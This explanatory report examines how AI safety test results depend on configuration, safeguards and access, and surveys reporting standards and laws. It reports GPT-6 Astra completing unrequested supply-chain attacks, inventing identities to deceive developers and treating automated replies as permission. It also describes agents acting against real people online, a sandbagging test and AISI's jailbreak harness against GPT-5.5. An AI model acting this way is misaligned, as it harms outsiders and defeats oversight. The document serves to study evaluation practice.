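By contrast, AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers when it studied GPT-6 Astra before its release, and looked at what the model did when a task was too hard. AISI published the results on 28 September 2026. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the model faced difficult security challenges after earlier attempts had failed, in an environment that appeared to give it internet access by accident. Other AI models simulated the responses to all its tool calls, so it never reached a real network.

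In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside the scope of the challenge. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In some runs Astra invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews.

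If AISI ran each model equally often, the smallest number of runs per model that gives both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% intervals would then be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but saying that Astra is "nearly five times as likely" to attack would be too precise.

The instructions affected the rate. After AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still completed such attacks occasionally. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* cites an earlier AISI figure of up to 12% for malicious actions when it was unclear whether the internet was in scope. The earlier test may have used different scenarios or counted different actions, so the rise to 29.2% doesn't show that Astra got worse.

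Astra often checked whether it could go ahead with an attack, and an automatic response left the decision to the model. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The other two models never asked. A clear refusal might have stopped some of the attacks, so the result partly depends on how an operator sets up automatic replies. But a model that treats an automated reply as permission to deceive strangers is a serious problem in any product that runs unattended.

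AISI thinks the main limitation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. It could have attacked more readily because it thought nobody would get hurt, or less readily because it suspected a test. Completing an attack also takes skill. GPT-5.5's zero may partly be because it tried and failed or didn't see how to begin, so the increase across the three models reflects both willingness and ability.

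OpenAI's own tests put the two newer models in the opposite order. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be right, because OpenAI described behaviour over a range of evaluations, while AISI concentrated on hard tasks with a tempting way to cheat. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, serious misbehaviour was about half as common in Astra as in GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often. On 9 September OpenAI added to Astra's card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. A company that plans to have Astra do difficult security work unsupervised should give more weight to AISI's result than to OpenAI's overall finding.

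Agents' Last Exam and AISI's test also measure different things. The testers on Agents' Last Exam left Fable 5's safeguards on, so their combined score estimates how much useful work a customer gets. It can't show what Fable 5 would do if someone got past the classifiers. AISI's 29.2% shows what Astra may do without classifiers, which matters when trusted users have fewer restrictions, when OpenAI uses the model internally, and when someone defeats the protections. OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, so the figure isn't the rate at which the ordinary product would attack outsiders. Estimating how often the safeguards succeed would require running the same simulation with them on.

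AISI has also tested models without safeguards to measure what they can do when someone asks them to attack. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took over a simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. The network had automated defences but no human or AI team responding to the attack, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. These results show that the newer models are much more skilled than GPT-5.6 Sol, but they can't show how often a customer could use that skill through OpenAI's product or how often the models would use it unasked.

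Testing without safeguards can itself be dangerous. AISI disclosed that in 10 of 122 runs of a separate evaluation, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers disabled, took the other two. A simulation prevents such harm, but it also gives the model more clues that its environment isn't real.

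### Unequal access

Outside testers can usually choose their questions but not the configuration they test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most third-party assessments rely on public information and products. A tester with an ordinary account can't switch off a classifier or obtain a helpful-only model. When developers give deeper access, they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

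Developers sometimes give outside evaluators generous access. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that OpenAI gave them versions with normal filters, without filters and without refusal training. They could test early versions of GPT-5 as well as the final candidates, and their longest continuous period of access was between two and three weeks. But *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that by July 2026 some testers said they were getting days instead of weeks. Larger security tests had also become very expensive to run.

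A model tends to look safer when outside testers have less time to examine it. Suppose a team finds one serious weakness every five days on average. In 15 days it would expect to find three, but in two days it would have a 67% chance of finding none (e^(−2/5)). If developer A gives the team 15 days and developer B gives it two, B's report could easily list fewer weaknesses even if the two models are equally vulnerable.

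A developer's data policy can prevent a comparison. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize, which runs abstract reasoning tests, withheld its private questions because Anthropic requires Fable 5 users' data to be kept for 30 days. Anthropic uses that data to look for misuse. No test result reflects this safeguard, but it removed Fable 5 from a ranking.

Even when outside testers have good access, their results go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in July. By November Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2, whose safeguards block far fewer requests, so FAR.AI's result of zero applies to the earlier safeguards.

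## Proposed standards for reporting safety results

Readers need to know more than the date of a test to interpret a safety figure. Researchers and developers have proposed several lists of details that should accompany a result. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests reading a safety evaluation as scientists read a paper, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims those measurements support. A reporting standard is useful to the extent that it lets an outsider answer both questions.

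### Matching the setup to the claim

In its May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claims and asks for a different setup and different evidence for each.

| Claim | Setup | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the system can do a certain kind of task | The strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably build | Harness, tools, budget, cost, and why the setup is a fair stand-in for that user |
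| Safeguard robustness: the protections withstand a certain attacker | The strongest credible attack by that attacker, within a stated budget | Protections in place, attack strategy, harness and effort |
| Controlled comparison: one system does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a set chosen in advance | All of these, plus cost and known limitations |

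A result that supports one of these claims may be weak evidence for another. FAR.AI's fixed attacks allowed a good comparison between products, but they support only a narrower claim about safeguards, because an expert would adapt the attacks. When the UK's AISI attacked GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, its experts found a universal jailbreak and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness around it. The harness inserted the jailbreak into the conversation and kept it there across turns and after blocks. The attack worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. Testers who pasted in the same jailbreak by hand might have judged it much less serious.

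OpenAI also wants evaluators to explain how they checked for anything that could have distorted the score, such as refusals, leaked questions, broken tasks or a model that underperforms on purpose. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checked GPT-5.5 for deliberate underperformance by letting it understand that high scores might block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the control samples. A reader who saw only the correct answers would miss the possibility that the model behaved well because it thought it was being tested.

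The playbook leaves open how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour, where "strongest setup" has no obvious meaning. One success shows that a model has a capability, but with misbehaviour the frequency matters too, and a tester who tries enough strange scenarios will probably find one where the model misbehaves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three approaches that the company uses together: running fixed scenarios on successive models, watching for misbehaviour in training and real use, and setting AI agents to search for failures.

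The first two approaches can give different rates. OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. The test made these models look worse than they were, but models that scored better on it still tended to do better in real use. It was therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often one would misbehave. A card could label each behaviour result as a comparison, a worst case or an estimate of frequency. AISI's 29.2% for Astra, for example, is closer to a worst case than to a frequency.

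### Details of a single test

OpenAI wants reports to identify the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards used in a test, and to give the budget, including attempts, tokens, time and cost. Reporting these details would have prevented many of the misreadings described so far. For instance, reports would have to mention the fallback on Terminal-Bench and the detectors that Gray Swan left off when it tested Fable 5.1.

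But OpenAI's list doesn't explicitly ask for the snapshot, which was the missing detail in the o1 card. STREAM, the checklist that Reed and colleagues applied to chemical and biological tests, does ask for it, along with the active protections. Other items cover the following:

- a sample question, and how the testers scored the answers
- the techniques they used to draw out the model's best performance
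- the uncertainty in the result
- how people did on the same test
- what result would have led the developer to a different conclusion

Few of the other proposals include the last item, which is one of the most useful. It would have supplied the score that Mowshowitz found missing from Anthropic's biology exercise for Mythos 5.2.

STREAM covers only the tests a developer ran. A developer could test just the released product, fill in every item and still give readers no result for the model an attacker would have after getting past the classifiers. Bowen and colleagues address this gap by requiring results both before and after mitigation, though they ask for less detail about each test.

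Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a check of whether the model did the right thing with a given input. This definition works for testing a model on its own. In a product, however, a classifier may stop the request or a different model may answer it, so the user may receive a much better or worse response than the model's own. A developer that follows the definition closely could report excellent results for a model in a badly protected product, or poor results for a model in a well-protected one.

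The proposed standards depend on how well developers describe their test setup. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic wants developers to document test configurations so that others can reproduce the results, to report statistical uncertainty, and to check AI graders against human experts. Anthropic also acknowledges that some evaluations run with the standard safeguards disabled, to measure the model's baseline behaviour. Documentation alone can't make those results reproducible, because outsiders may have no way to switch off the same classifiers, even if they know which ones were off.

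### Several configurations in one table

Gringras proposes a Scaffold Safety Scorecard ("scaffold" is another word for harness), a table for each model with safety measures as rows and configurations as columns. Of the proposals, this one deals most directly with configurations, because an untested configuration leaves a visible gap in the table. Results from his experiment show what part of a scorecard for Claude Opus 4.6 might look like.

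| Claude Opus 4.6 | Direct API | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that resisted the user's opinion | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% |
| Safe answers on all three multiple-choice tests, counting unreadable answers as unsafe | 84.5% | 83.3% | 83.5% | 69.8% |
| The same, leaving out unreadable answers | 84.7% | 83.5% | 83.7% | 74.0% |

The last two rows come from the same runs. In map-reduce, software could not find a usable answer in 5.7% of Opus 4.6's responses. The drop from the direct API is 14.7 or 10.7 points, depending on how the scorer treats those responses. Counting them as unsafe makes sense for a customer who needs an answer, but not for someone studying the model's values. A scorecard should therefore give the scoring rule as well as the configuration for each cell.

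The second row also shows why a scorecard needs separate rows for separate harms. The 84.5% figure combines bias, truthfulness and sycophancy, which hides the fact that Opus 4.6 agreed with the user about half the time. Gringras estimated how reliably one overall safety score would distinguish models across his tests and setups. On a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), the estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. This estimate is too uncertain to show that an overall score is worthless, but such a score is a poor basis for deciding to release a model.

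The main difficulty is the number of columns. Gringras asked each model 2,617 questions in each of four setups, or 10,468 per model. Varying the system prompt, reasoning, classifiers and fallback, with two settings for each, would produce 16 configurations and 41,872 questions per model. Adding tools or longer conversations would increase the number further. Developers would have to choose which columns to fill, and a self-interested one could leave out those with the worst results. A reasonable minimum would be a column for each product on sale and one for the model without protections. For Anthropic's September release, that would include Fable 5.1 on claude.ai and on the API, each with its classifiers on, and Mythos 5.1 as trusted partners receive it.

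### Assembling results from many sources

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) starts from results that are already public, rather than relying on a developer or tester to fill in a scorecard. Its software gathers scores from leaderboards, testing tools and contributors, matches different names for the same model or benchmark, and adds warnings. The June 2026 version described in the paper covers 101,955 results for 5,816 models. Readers can see who reported a score, how well the benchmark is documented, whether anyone could rerun the test, and whether scores from different setups or organisations disagree.

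The collection shows how little information usually accompanies a score. Reuel and colleagues looked for a few basic settings needed to rerun each test, and at least one was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both developers and outsiders, developers supplied none of the basic settings on average, and outsiders supplied 16.6%. Some of the missing details may be in long PDFs that the software didn't read, so the figures are better evidence of what a reader can easily find than of what developers have disclosed.

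Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, so there was no other result to check it against. Where more than one organisation had reported the same measure, the scores differed by more than the software's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

That threshold is too crude for safety results. Fable 5.1's harmless response rates on the API and on claude.ai differ by 4.86 points. If 5% means five percentage points, the software would not flag this difference, even though the failure rate on the API is 11 times as high as on claude.ai and the ranking against Opus 5 reverses. On a small test, the threshold can flag differences that are due to chance. If a model with a true score of 80% takes a 100-question test twice, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 5.7 points, so the two scores will differ by more than 5 points about a third of the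 time by chance. Reuel and colleagues list the uniform threshold and the lack of any allowance for sampling error as limitations. For safety results, it would be better to compare failure rates and account for sampling error.

The software also doesn't require much of the information that matters in a product. For an ordinary question-and-answer test, it requires the temperature and the maximum answer length. For agents, it also checks for the harness, the evaluation plan and the evaluation's limits. A result could pass this check without any mention of classifiers or fallback.

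Two similarly named proposals are simpler. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) designed a short summary that lists a model's test results with the benchmark, the measure and the type of prompt, and has space for outside risk assessments. They filled it in for three models, largely to see what was missing. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they found a description of a safety review but no results from it. Their layout has no field for safeguards, so a developer who tested with the classifiers off would have to say so in a footnote. The wider proposal usefully includes a procedure for disputing a published claim, with a named team and a deadline for its reply.

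Audit cards describe the circumstances of an outside assessment, such as who carried it out and what access they had. These details can affect a result as much as the model's settings do. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators have no uniform rules, have much less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest. An audit card would at least show how long each team had with the model.

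### The Fable 5.1 result as a full record

Taken together, the proposals would turn Anthropic's headline result on harmful requests into a record like the one below.

| Field | API result | claude.ai result | In the card? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | How the model handles single harmful requests without a product's instructions | How it handles them with the site's instructions | In part: readers have to infer it from the setup |
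| Test content | Harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages | The same | Yes |
| Version | Final snapshot | Final snapshot | Yes, through a general statement |
| System prompt | None | A near-final version of Fable 5.1's own | Yes, though the released prompt may differ |
| Reasoning | Always on | Always on | Yes |
| Safeguards | Production safeguards off | Production safeguards off | Yes |
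| Scoring | A response passes if it doesn't help with the harm, strictly graded | The same | Yes |
| Number of responses | Missing | Missing | Not with the table |
| Harmless response rate | 94.67% ± 0.73 | 99.53% ± 0.08 | Yes |
| Meaning of the margin | Missing | Missing | Not with the table |
| Over-refusal rate | 0% | 0.34% | Yes |
| Rates with all safeguards on | Missing | Missing | No |

Anthropic supplies most of the fields, which is much better than the typical result in Reuel and colleagues' collection, but readers must gather them from the general introduction, the chapter's definitions, the table and the discussion around it. A short label, such as "Final model, claude.ai system prompt, production safeguards off", would fit beside the figure. Anyone who quoted the 99.53% with that label would be unlikely to present it as the safety rate of claude.ai.

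The missing number of responses is a smaller omission, but it leaves readers guessing. If the margins are simple 95% intervals, the API figure is based on about 3,600 responses (1.96² × 0.9467 × 0.0533 / 0.0073²) and the claude.ai figure on about 28,000. Spread evenly, 3,600 responses would give only 32 for each combination of policy area and language, so the API test could not reliably detect a weakness in, for example, answers to drug questions in one language. If Anthropic allowed for repeated versions of the same request, the true numbers would be different. Stating both response counts in the caption would remove the need to guess. The last row is the most important omission because readers cannot fill it in by calculation.

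Comparing Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 would require a second record. The reasoning entries would differ, and perhaps the system prompt entries too, so readers could see at a glance that the ranking on claude.ai compares two products, not just two models.

### A common setup or the strongest one

Even with complete records, testers disagree about which setup to use. Some prefer a fixed setup for every model, so that differences in scores reflect differences between the models. METR takes this approach when estimating the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. It uses the same tasks and scoring for every model and chooses from a small number of harnesses. When it added tasks and moved to new testing software, it retested models under the new conditions instead of mixing old and new results. OpenAI cites METR's approach as an appropriate use of a standard setup.

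Other testers want to see each system at its strongest, because a common setup can make a dangerous model look harmless. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives an example from Google DeepMind, which first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. It later recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. The argument for the higher figure is that a real user can often try several times and keep the best output. This is convincing for a task like speeding up a program, where the user can time each version, but weaker for research whose quality is hard to judge, because the user may not know which attempt to keep.

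The choice of harness can change the conclusion of a safety test. Suppose Model A scores 40% on a test of cyberattacks and Model B scores 50% when both use a shared harness. With harnesses built for each model, A reaches 70% and B reaches 55%. If the danger threshold is 60%, the shared-harness results make B look more dangerous and put both models below the threshold, even though a skilled attacker could get A above it.

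One problem with testing at full strength is that the result depends partly on the skill of the engineers who built the harness, and they usually know their own company's models best. Anka Reuel, who co-wrote *Evaluation Cards*, told NPR that widening a test from a model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds many more sources of variation. A developer that wants a low danger score also has a reason to stop improving the harness early, and outsiders would struggle to prove that a stronger one was possible. A shared setup gives developers less opportunity to do this.

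The obvious solution is to report both results and label them. OpenAI has moved some way towards this. It advises outside evaluators on how to get the strongest performance from its models, and asks those testing capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, which is close to what users have. It also suggests Codex's open-source command-line version as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. This would be convenient but may not be neutral, because OpenAI presumably develops Codex with its own models in mind. Testing every model in several harnesses chosen in advance, which OpenAI also recommends, would reduce any advantage this gives its models.

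Reporting both results requires additional runs, but building the harnesses may cost more. AISI's median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network cost $168. At that price, ten runs in each of two harnesses would cost about $3,400, which any leading developer can afford. OpenAI says tailoring a harness to each task and system is impractical at present. Twenty tests on five systems, for example, would need 100 harnesses.

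Testers could save effort by using the common setup throughout and adding the strongest one only where the result might change a decision about release. The common setup's scores may not show where that is. Model A's 40% looked comfortably below the threshold, and the danger appeared only with the specially built harness. It is safer to first try strong elicitation on a few tasks in every dangerous area and see how much the scores rise. If they rise by 30 points, as Model A's did, the full test is worth running.

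For misuse risks, the higher of the two results should guide decisions about safeguards, since attackers will look for the strongest setup they can get. A customer choosing between two models will usually learn more from the result from the shared setup, unless the customer also plans to build a harness.

### Objections

One objection is that developers will train their models to pass whatever a standard measures. Anthropic notes that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game. Most of the proposals are less vulnerable to this because they specify what to record and leave the choice of tests open. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks where possible and checking whether the model can recite details of a task before solving it. Outsiders can't inspect private tasks, so including a sample question, as STREAM proposes, is a sensible compromise. The Scaffold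 Safety Scorecard is more vulnerable if its columns become fixed. A developer could then tune its model for the listed harnesses while customers use others, unless testers sometimes add one that the developer hasn't seen.

Detailed reports could also help attackers, and OpenAI allows exceptions to its list for security and confidentiality. But few of the fields reveal anything useful to an attacker. Knowing that a test allowed 15 attempts with the classifiers on doesn't help anyone build a weapon, though the wording of a successful jailbreak might. A report can leave out the jailbreak and still describe the attacker's skill, budget and success rate. The exception is more likely to cause trouble if developers use it too freely, and outsiders can't easily tell when they do. A developer could at least mark a result "withheld" and give a reason, so that readers don't assume the test never took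 place.

A developer could completely document a test with ten easy questions, so a complete record isn't evidence of a safe model, though some readers may take it that way. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their completeness score reflects whether the documentation is adequate, not whether the test was rigorous. They avoid grades and rankings, but each benchmark gets a score between 0 and 1, and someone will probably sort by it. A completed field can also lack the detail a reader needs. The safety result that Dhar and colleagues found for OLMo 2, an open model, was a single average of 80.6 over six datasets, which doesn't show whether the model's weakness was toxic language, bias or something else.

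The most serious objection is that a standard could lock in poor measures. Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* concedes that researchers have little scientific consensus to draw on. Ryan reports Anthropic's point that a model could score well on refusal rates by refusing every question about suicide, yet fail to support a person in crisis or direct them to help. An early standard that required only refusal rates would have given developers an incentive to build such a model.

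Standardising the description of a test is safer than standardising the test, because developers can replace a bad measure and keep the same reporting fields, but the fields can still go out of date. Temperature and answer length were sensible fields when a test meant sending a question to one model. Reporting them would not have explained the 37.6-point difference between Fable 5's two scores on GPQA Diamond, which came from fallback. Reuel and colleagues have a procedure through which contributors can propose new fields, and any lasting standard will need something similar.

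### Adoption so far

Developers have adopted these ideas unevenly. OpenAI has given guidance on harnesses and, since GPT-5, has let METR and Apollo Research see its models' reasoning to look for deception and signs that a model suspects it is being tested. But its card for GPT-6 Astra, published three months after the playbook, gave Gray Swan's prompt-injection result without stating the reasoning setting or listing the safeguards. The playbook covers both, but it addresses outside evaluators' reports, and OpenAI may not have meant it to apply to its own cards. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI says it is still extending its fixed behaviour tests to more of the harnesses that customers use.

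Anthropic published its recommendations ten weeks after the Fable 5.1 card, so it is too early to judge their effect. The card already followed some of them by reporting over-refusals alongside harmful answers, including longer conversations and giving margins of error.

Researchers have been the main users of the other proposals. Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to reports that developers had written before it existed, and Dhar and colleagues filled in their three cards themselves. The Evaluation Cards software is running with results from 30 organisations, and anyone can host a copy. Its creators are working on integration with Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and are in contact with AISI and its American counterpart. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, much of the testing still takes place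 inside the companies, under frameworks each has set up for itself. Researchers may therefore criticise a developer that leaves a field blank, but none of these proposals can make it fill the field in.

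## What laws and public bodies require developers to disclose

As of December 2026, four laws cover safety reports on the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) already apply, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. For the EU, the table uses the Code of Practice, which is one way to comply with the AI Act.

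| Rules | Must the developer publish safety results? | Must it name the version and safeguards tested? | Must it test with safeguards off as well as on? | Must results be comparable with other developers'? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Only a summary, and only where necessary | Yes, but to the regulator | Nearly, for the most serious risks | No |
| California SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | No | No | No |
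| New York RAISE Act | A transparency report | Not in the template it shares with California | Not in the shared template | Not in the shared template |
| Illinois SB 315 | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Not in the shared template | Not in the shared template | Not in the shared template |

### What the EU's regulator receives

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which is roughly the risk that the most capable models could cause large-scale harm. These duties are binding, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers must assess and mitigate such risks without a clear account of what that means in practice. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* provides the detail in a chapter on safety and security, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted as independent experts for the European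 Commission. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. CSET says that signing brings a "presumption of conformity", but the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

A signatory must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it puts the model on the market. The AI Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if it gets an interim report first. The full report has to include many of the details that are missing from public cards:

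- the versions on sale, "including differences in systemic risk mitigations and systemic risks"
- the system prompt
- how the developer ran, scored and elicited each relevant test, and how the scores compare across versions and settings
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each of those tests
- why the developer considers the risk acceptable, and what would invalidate that reasoning

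A developer with a release like Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would therefore have to explain how the two products' safeguards differ and how that changes the risk.

The Code comes close to requiring developers to report results both with and without safeguards. The report must compare the risks "with safety and security mitigations implemented and with the model fully elicited". Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as skilfully as the relevant attackers could. They must also have suitable access to the version with the fewest protections, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists".

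The words "if it exists" mean that a developer doesn't have to build a helpful-only model. The comparison is also between risk levels, which the Code allows developers to express in words such as "moderate" or "critical". A developer could therefore satisfy the clause without running the same test in both configurations, though it would still have to hand over the results of any relevant tests it ran. Bowen and colleagues' proposal for reporting results before and after mitigation is stricter on this point.

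Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, and the Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. METR had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days, but the two periods are not directly comparable because the Code's also includes designing the tests and analysing the results.

### When an old result will do

The Code also covers the problem in the o1 card, which reported results from an earlier snapshot. Developers must update the Model Report if they have reason to believe that a change has materially undermined their case for accepting the risk. Examples include "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute", which covers both the released o1 and a "pro" setting. If a developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model.

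Developers can skip some of this work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one they have already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also be unaware of any difference in the model's abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably make it materially more dangerous. But the benchmarks can be "light-weight", and the developer first judges whether a difference matters.

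### What the public gets

The public is entitled to much less information than the AI Office. Signatories have to publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, and they need to give only "high-level descriptions" of the results and protections. A developer could send the AI Office one set of results with safeguards on and another with them off, and publish neither.

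The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to models and have models recalled (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

These powers let the AI Office compare developers better than any outside reader can, because it can read their reports without redactions, except those that national security laws require. But the Code doesn't make developers use the same tests, so the AI Office would still have trouble comparing two companies' biology results, for example. It could use its access to run the same test on every model, if it had enough skilled staff. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs who led the drafting called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow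 to 100 people.

### California's summaries

California's law applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. With each new model, they must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add "summaries" of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card that includes this information meets the requirement, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

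The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers only the risk of a single incident that contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with certain weapons, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Results on self-harm, drug advice and needless refusals mostly fall outside this definition, so reporting them in California is largely voluntary.

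The law does not require a summary to identify the snapshot or the safeguards tested. Suppose a model scores 60 on a weapons test with its safeguards off and 2 with them on, and the developer's danger threshold is 50. The developer could publish only the 2 and accurately describe it as the finished product's score. The law forbids any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", and a court might find the omission misleading, but the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Under the Code, the AI Office would receive both scores.

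The developer also has considerable control over when it must report. A "substantially modified version" of a model needs a new transparency report, but the developer describes in its own safety framework (the document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risk) how it decides whether a modification is substantial. One developer might count a new "pro" setting or a looser set of classifiers as substantial, and another might not.

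A developer must publish a transparency report even if it releases a model only to trusted partners, because the law covers any model that a developer makes available "to a third party for use", unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A release like Mythos 5.1 would therefore need a report, but not separate results from those for Fable 5.1.

The rule on redactions is more helpful to readers because it lets them see that something is missing. Developers can remove trade secrets and security details from a published report, but they must generally describe "the character and justification of the redaction" and keep the full text for five years. The rule doesn't help with tests that the developer never mentions.

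The legislature considered stronger measures. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Amendments later cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and moved assessments of models in internal use from public reports to confidential summaries for the state, according to a later Assembly analysis. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the final law against ten governance principles and called it "foundational but limited". The scores depend on the choice of principles, but the description fits the law's treatment of test results.

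### New York, Illinois and the first audits

New York amended its RAISE Act before it took effect, and the amended version closely resembles California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the California, New York and Illinois laws use the "same core regulatory template". All three require large developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes. If New York's transparency reports follow the template closely, they will leave readers with the same questions about versions and safeguards.

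Illinois follows the template too. The definition of catastrophic risk in the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, begins in almost the same words as California's. Developers must publish a transparency report before releasing a new or substantially modified model and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

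The main difference between Illinois's law and those of California and New York is that Illinois requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Cooley interprets this as part of a broader move away from relying on documents that developers write about themselves (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

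Latham & Watkins calls these "compliance audits" because they check whether a developer followed its own framework, and they don't repeat the safety tests. If a developer promises in its framework to run its biology tests on the final snapshot but uses an earlier one, an auditor with access to the test records should notice. If the framework never mentions snapshots, the auditor has no such promise to check, and the developer could pass the audit with results as hard to interpret as those in the o1 card.

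Many AI developers' safety frameworks are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important decisions, including whether to pause development.

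The scores reflect written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises. The researchers also accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

Laws in California and Illinois may give developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a precise promise is easier to break. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. California partly counters the incentive to be vague by requiring developers to publish and justify any material change to a framework within 30 days, so a company must disclose when it weakens a promise.

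### From a legal duty to a card

It is hard to show that any of these laws changed a particular card, because large developers published long cards before the laws existed. California accepts a system card as the required report, so a company with a detailed card may have had little to add.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a duty to inform a regulator could lead to disclosure in a model card. METR wrote it for a hypothetical developer and marked which parts came from the EU Code and which from California's law. The Code requires developers to tell the AI Office how they identified the risks they assessed. In the August 2025 version, the developer promises to explain this in its model cards, including why it left some risks out. Readers of such a card would know whether the developer had deliberately left out a test.

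METR's November 2025 version accounts for California's law and adds a section on reports about the risks of internal use. Developers have to write new summaries of these risks, but California keeps the summaries confidential, so the public safety cards need not change.

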